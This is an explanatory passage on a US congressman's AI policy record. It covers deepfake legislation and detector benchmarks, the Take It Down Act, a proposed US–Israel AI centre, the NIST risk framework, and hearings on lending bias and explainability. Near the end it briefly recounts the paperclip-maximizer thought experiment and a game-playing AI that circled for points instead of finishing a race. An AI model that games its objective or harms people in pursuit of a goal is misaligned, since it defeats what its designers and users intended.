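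The act's title became dated at that point, but most of its provisions still applied because the drafters had anticipated other methods. The act includes a finding that GANs were unlikely to remain the only way to make credible deepfakes. Most of NIST's duties, and the joint report, also cover "other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content", while the NSF's research covers manipulated content however it was made. Only one clause, on consulting outsiders about basic measurement research, is limited to GANs.

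The detectors adapted less easily, because many had learned to spot regular patterns that GANs leave in an image, and diffusion models leave different ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on recent fakes made with a range of methods, using 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. Compared with older benchmarks, the detectors' AUC fell by 50 per cent on video, 48 per cent on audio and 45 per cent on images. Commercial detectors did better, as did open ones after further training on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. The material is now two years old, and both generators and detectors have improved since. The more lasting lesson is the gap between laboratory scores and results on real fakes, which is the kind of measurement problem the act gave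 to NIST.

Ordinary people do not do very well either. In an online quiz reported by Microsoft researchers in 2025, more than 12,500 people judged whether images were real or AI-made, and 62 per cent of their some 287,000 answers were right. That is better than guessing, but it gives little support to Wexton's idea that people could learn to tell the difference, at least from the image alone.

### The Take It Down Act

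In January 2025, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, reintroduced a bill to make social media companies remove nonconsensual deepfake pornography, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfake Porn Legislation Leads Cruz's Commerce Agenda* (2025) reported. Congress passed the bill, and Trump signed it in May as the Take It Down Act.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that fail to comply.

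This is almost the opposite of Gonzalez's approach, and it barely depends on detection. A platform must remove an image published without the consent of the person shown, whether or not the image is fake. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that 48 hours is too short to check a complaint, so platforms would remove lawful material to be safe.

The Take It Down Act, however, is much narrower than the IOGAN Act. It does not cover a faked speech by a candidate or a cloned voice used in a scam, unless intimate images are involved. Those were the cases that worried Gonzalez in 2019, and people still have to work out what is real in them.

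## Competition with China and the regulation of AI

Gonzalez's worry about foreign deepfakes was part of a broader concern that the United States would fall behind in AI and leave other countries to decide how people use it. He backed voluntary standards at home and joint research with allies. He often warned against overregulation, but in AI Task Force hearings he also accepted the case for some new rules.

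### The US–Israel AI Center Act

On 3 September 2021 Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat who also sat on the AI Task Force, introduced the United States–Israel Artificial Intelligence Center Act (H.R. 5148), with Gonzalez as co-lead. The bill would have required the secretary of state to set up a joint research centre in the United States, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and other agency heads. Universities and companies from both countries would have collaborated on subjects such as machine learning, object detection and speech recognition, according to The Lobby News' *United States–Israel Artificial Intelligence Center Act* (2021).

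The centre would have received $50 million over five years, partly to compete with China, according to Jewish Insider's *Bipartisan group to introduce bill promoting U.S.-Israel AI cooperation legislation* (2021). That is $10 million a year, about a fortieth of what the NAIRR task force later proposed to spend annually on shared computing. It could support a modest institute but would have done little to change the balance with China.

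The two lead sponsors made different cases for the bill. In *Auchincloss Introduces Bill to Create a U.S.-Israel Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2021), from the Office of Congressman Jake Auchincloss, Auchincloss spoke of "the emerging threat of the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). Gonzalez did not mention China, but called Israel the closest US ally in the Middle East and said effective AI was "crucial to both ours and Israel's national interests".

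Because the State Department would have run the project, the bill went to the Foreign Affairs Committee, where Gonzalez had no seat. That committee's Middle East subcommittee received it on 12 October 2021, and it died there, according to LegiScan's *United States–Israel Artificial Intelligence Center Act* (2021). Gonzalez and Michael Waltz of Florida were its only Republican sponsors. Ripon Advance wrongly reported in the headline of *Joint U.S.-Israel AI center established under bipartisan Gonzalez bill* that the centre already existed.

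Auchincloss also tried to add the centre to that year's House defence bill. His version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–13* (Auchincloss), would have required the State Department to consult the head of the NSF, among other officials. It is unclear whether the House adopted it. Three weeks after Gonzalez left Congress, Auchincloss told the House in *Cementing the United States-Israel AI Partnership* (Auchincloss, 2023) that he planned to reintroduce the bill.

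### China and democratic allies

In January 2021, Gonzalez led a bipartisan letter with partners from the G-7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. According to the headline of his press release, as listed by ProPublica, the letter was about holding the Chinese Communist Party accountable. The headline does not mention AI.

Two days later, on 27 January, he was one of 23 House Republicans who signed a letter to President Biden that dealt with AI directly. Elise Stefanik of New York was the first signatory. The signatories called China the greatest threat to the United States and its allies this century and cited its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 (House Science Committee Republicans, 2021). They asked Biden to raise Chinese technology at the G-7 and in NATO, and to create new groups of democracies to work on technology together. They also wanted him to help technology companies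 in allied countries cooperate, and to push for "fair and ethical technology standards" in international bodies.

The letter's most concrete request was to help allies screen foreign investment, as the United States already did, so that they would not accidentally hand over sensitive technology. It did not include a request for limits on exports of advanced chips, which became a central part of US policy towards Chinese AI from October 2022. The letter is the most detailed position on AI and China that carries Gonzalez's name, but he was one of 23 signatories, so it is weaker evidence of his views than his own words would be.

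Gonzalez made his own clearest statement on the subject in December 2019, when he said that if the United States did not lead now, it could "leave the door open" for other countries to have more say in how people use AI. He did not name China there either. His argument is about who sets the rules, so it supports writing American standards at least as much as spending more on research.

Gonzalez also introduced bills on Chinese influence at universities, China's economic data, financial threats from the Chinese Communist Party, and Taiwan's membership in the International Monetary Fund, none of which was about AI.

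### The request to NIST

Gonzalez made that 2019 statement to promote a letter to NIST. He and Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, asked the agency on 12 December to develop a framework of voluntary published guidance for organisations on AI. According to Future Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they wanted to encourage innovation and make ethical practice more consistent across industry and government. BSA (2019), a software industry group that supported the request, also named Pete Olson and the Washington Democrat Suzan DelBene as taking part.

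The letter's supporters expected guidance to speed up AI adoption. A hospital or bank may hesitate to buy a system it has no accepted way to judge, and guidance could give it more confidence. Business groups supported the idea for similar reasons. In June 2020 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) told House appropriators that a voluntary NIST framework would be "pro-innovation" and support American leadership.

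The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which also created the NAIRR task force, then required NIST to write an AI risk management framework, as House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren, Lujan Lead Letter Urging Multilingual Translation of the NIST AI Risk* explains. NIST published the first version in January 2023.

The framework's most important similarity to the request is that it is voluntary. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2023) also described it as flexible and meant for organisations of all sizes. The 2019 letter was largely about helping AI spread, while the framework is about finding and reducing the harm AI might do. It divides that work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Gonzalez and Soto asked early, but industry also wanted a framework and NIST was carrying out a law, so the letter's influence is hard to measure.

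One objection to voluntary guidance is that a careless company can ignore it. Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, told the AI Task Force in October 2021 that companies had little incentive to build ethics into development, because a slower company could lose the market to a faster one. She added that AI testing was "uneven at best" because there were no enforceable standards for it. Gonzalez's side could reply that regulators need agreed ways of measuring a system before they can write sensible rules, and that a framework can help provide those measures.

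His point about international influence has held up fairly well. Democrats on the House Science Committee later urged NIST to translate the framework because organisations in non-English-speaking countries were struggling to manage AI risks without good standards of their own.

### Bias in lending

Gonzalez discussed regulation in the most detail as ranking member of the AI Task Force. At his first hearing in that role, on 7 May 2021, he warned that overregulation "may have a chilling effect on the deployment of these technologies". He repeated the warning almost word for word that October.

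Gonzalez thought AI could help lenders reach people whom traditional credit scores leave out. Melissa Koide, who runs the research group FinRegLab, told the hearing that the most widely used models cannot score about 20 per cent of American adults. The share is nearly 30 per cent among African Americans and Hispanics, compared with 16 per cent among white and Asian people. But she said that the effect on fairness depended on the data a lender used, and that some studies had found harm.

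A lending model can break the law even if nobody intended to discriminate. Stephen Hayes, a civil rights lawyer, told the task force that a model is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and either serves no valid interest or has a less discriminatory alternative. To look for an alternative, a lender replaces variables in the model until it finds a version that predicts about as well but has a smaller gap between groups. According to Hayes, some banks had done this for years, but many lenders did not.

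Gonzalez questioned Dave Girouard, the head of Upstart, a company whose AI models help banks decide whom to lend to. Upstart had approached the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before launching and, after years of work, obtained a no-action letter, a regulator's statement that it does not intend to act against a company over a described practice. Gonzalez called the business "inspiring" but asked whether the bureau could handle a hundred companies in the same way.

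Girouard said it could not, and that wide and responsible use of such models would need "some form of legislation or rulemaking to standardize how testing is done". According to the House Committee on Financial Services transcript, Gonzalez answered, "I couldn't agree more," and asked for Girouard's ideas on what the rules might be. He thus agreed on the need for new AI rules five months before he repeated his warning about overregulation. The two positions are compatible if he objected to vague or costly rules and welcomed ones that made clear how a lender could comply. None of the press-release headlines that ProPublica collected up to May 2022 announces a bill of his on testing, so he may not have taken the idea further.

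Maxine Waters, the full committee's Democratic chairwoman, said that lawmakers could not keep telling regulators to improve. "We have to force them to do better," she said. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited an investigation by consumer advocates that alleged Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black colleges more for loans. Girouard rejected the finding, and Hayes's firm was monitoring Upstart under a settlement. The dispute is a good argument for an agreed test, because without one a company and its critics can each choose a method that favours them.

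Some Republicans were more sceptical than Gonzalez. Van Taylor of Texas suggested that more regulation would raise Upstart's costs and therefore its interest rates. Girouard accepted that higher costs would have some effect, but said regulation can also provide "clarity that actually helps adoption".

In October, Gonzalez supported his warning by citing Rayid Ghani, a Carnegie Mellon professor, who had told the task force that algorithms are not inherently biased or unbiased but generalise from past data. Gonzalez attributed this testimony to the May hearing, but Ghani had testified in February 2020. Ghani had also drawn a different conclusion. According to the House Committee on Financial Services, he said that people decide what an algorithm should do, and that regulators needed training to enforce rules that "should exist regardless of AI".

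### Outputs and inner workings

The October 2021 hearing also dealt with explainability, or how far people can understand why an AI system reached a decision. A neural network may combine thousands of internal numbers to score one loan application, and no single number explains the score. A regulator can test the system by comparing its decisions for different groups, or try to examine its internal workings.

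Foster asked the witnesses which approach was better. Gonzalez then asked Miriam Vogel, who ran EqualAI, a non-profit that works on bias, whether it was right to look mainly at outputs "as opposed to opening up the hood". Vogel did not fully agree. "I do think it is a balance," she said, according to the hearing transcript (House Committee on Financial Services, *Beyond I, Robot*, 2022). She said that outputs were very important, partly because so many systems were already in use, but that regulators also needed some understanding of an AI system's inner workings when it made sensitive decisions. Gonzalez replied that some algorithms were already producing less biased results, and that he hoped to learn what their makers were doing right.

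Foster had left the question open in October, but he took a firmer position at a hearing in May 2022. He said regulators "must be able to look under the hood" of businesses that use AI, especially in finance, and that algorithms must be "accountable, explainable, and adjustable". Pressley wanted frequent independent audits. The division was not strictly partisan, since Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia Republican, wanted companies to keep records of everything that went into an algorithm so that investigators could trace the source of a bias.

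Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, gave a good reason to judge algorithms by their outputs. He had once built an algorithm that predicted a utility company's revenue very well, though he had "no idea how it worked". King added that showing the public every part of a neural network would not make it understandable. Testing outputs also lets a company protect its trade secrets.

But checking outputs alone is not enough in lending. As Koide had explained in May, a lender that refuses credit or offers worse terms than the applicant expected has to explain why. Comparing approval rates between groups cannot explain the decision about an individual applicant. Vogel's answer therefore seems better suited to lending than the view Gonzalez put to her, although he phrased it as a question and may not have held it firmly.

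### The cost of rules

Gonzalez also argued that regulation protects large companies. At the October hearing he told Aaron Cooper of BSA that "the higher the regulatory burden, the more you entrench incumbents", because a start-up may be unable to afford to comply. Cooper had recommended flexible rules, arguing that an AI system for improving crop yields needs different treatment from one that chooses videos for children.

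At the May 2022 hearing, Gonzalez cited a 2015 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis to support this concern. The study estimated that compliance cost small banks 22 per cent of their net income. He wanted banks to use AI to comply more cheaply, and regulators to use it to find money laundering and other problems faster. In the House Committee on Financial Services' *Keeping Up with the Codes* (2022), he said that "decreasing regulatory cost does not necessarily mean decreased regulation". He also expected these tools to improve consumer protection.

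Foster shared Gonzalez's interest but was more worried about how such tools could fail. His example was a system that learns to recognise suspicious transactions from an experienced inspector's decisions. If the inspector is racist, the system will learn the same bias. Criminals could also flood it with harmless transactions to train it to ignore a few serious ones. Gonzalez also listed bias and the protection of personal information among the difficulties, and he asked American and British regulators how they dealt with biased models.

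Kelly Lay of the National Credit Union Administration told Gonzalez that AI was expensive for small credit unions, many of which had few staff. She wanted her agency to have the power to examine the technology companies that served them, so that credit unions could use its findings when choosing a supplier. Gonzalez said that helping credit unions vet suppliers "makes a lot of sense", but he did not endorse Foster's bill to give the agency that power.

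### Privacy and digital identity

Gonzalez supported Foster's Improving Digital Identity Act outright. The bill would have set up a task force in the president's office to make it easier for people to prove who they are online. For example, someone opening a bank account could ask the agency that issued their passport or driving licence to confirm the details electronically. The bill would also have required NIST to write standards for the federal government's own identity services, but it did not become law.

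At a hearing in July 2021, Gonzalez said customers often felt they had to hand over every important detail about themselves to open an account. Criminals used stolen records and social media information to impersonate people. He said financial firms suffered about 300 times as many cyberattacks as other businesses. He also hoped better identity checks would help poorer Americans get bank accounts.

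The witnesses he questioned expected difficulties even if the bill passed. In the House Committee on Financial Services' *I Am Who I Say I Am* (2021), Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told him that digital licences might take 15 years to become common unless Congress gave states money for them. Elizabeth Renieris, a technology ethicist at Notre Dame, worried that the bill relied on people consenting to the use of their data. Her objection is serious because a person who needs a bank account may have little freedom to refuse.

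### Social media and children

Gonzalez was more concerned about algorithms when children were involved. In October 2021 he called reports that TikTok's algorithms promoted inappropriate content to young users "extremely troubling". He wanted Congress to consider reforms to protect children from harmful algorithms and give families more information about how their data was used. He said that a world in which parents had no control over what an algorithm showed their children was "not an ideal outcome". King told him that no single measure would solve the problem.

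Auchincloss wanted to go further and hold companies liable for the algorithms they chose to use. The hearing took place soon after a former Facebook employee had told the Senate that the company's algorithm should be subject to liability laws. Gonzalez did not address liability. His argument about incumbents might be an objection to it, but Congress could exempt start-ups by limiting such a rule to the largest platforms.

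In February 2021 Gonzalez and Ann Kuster, a New Hampshire Democrat, wrote to Biden about child exploitation, and Gonzalez reintroduced his END Child Exploitation Act that month.

### Severe risks and statements since 2023

Foster opened the October 2021 hearing with an old joke about an all-powerful AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and starts killing people because they get in the way. He used it to criticise Facebook, which he accused of destroying rational political debate in pursuit of profit. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI use the same story to explain how a capable system could do terrible harm while following its instructions.

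Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor, testified that no robot apocalypse was coming and that talk of one was a deliberate distraction from present harms such as discrimination. King did not discuss catastrophe but gave small examples of systems that had followed their instructions in unintended ways, including a boat in a video game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

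Gonzalez did not respond to any of this. He asked King about children's data, and his opening statement was about bias, transparency and innovation. It is unclear whether he thought AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. His warnings about overregulation do not show whether he did, because they were mainly about lending and other existing uses of AI.

It is also unclear whether he has spoken publicly about AI since leaving the House. At these hearings, he spoke about systems older than ChatGPT, such as credit models and social media feeds.
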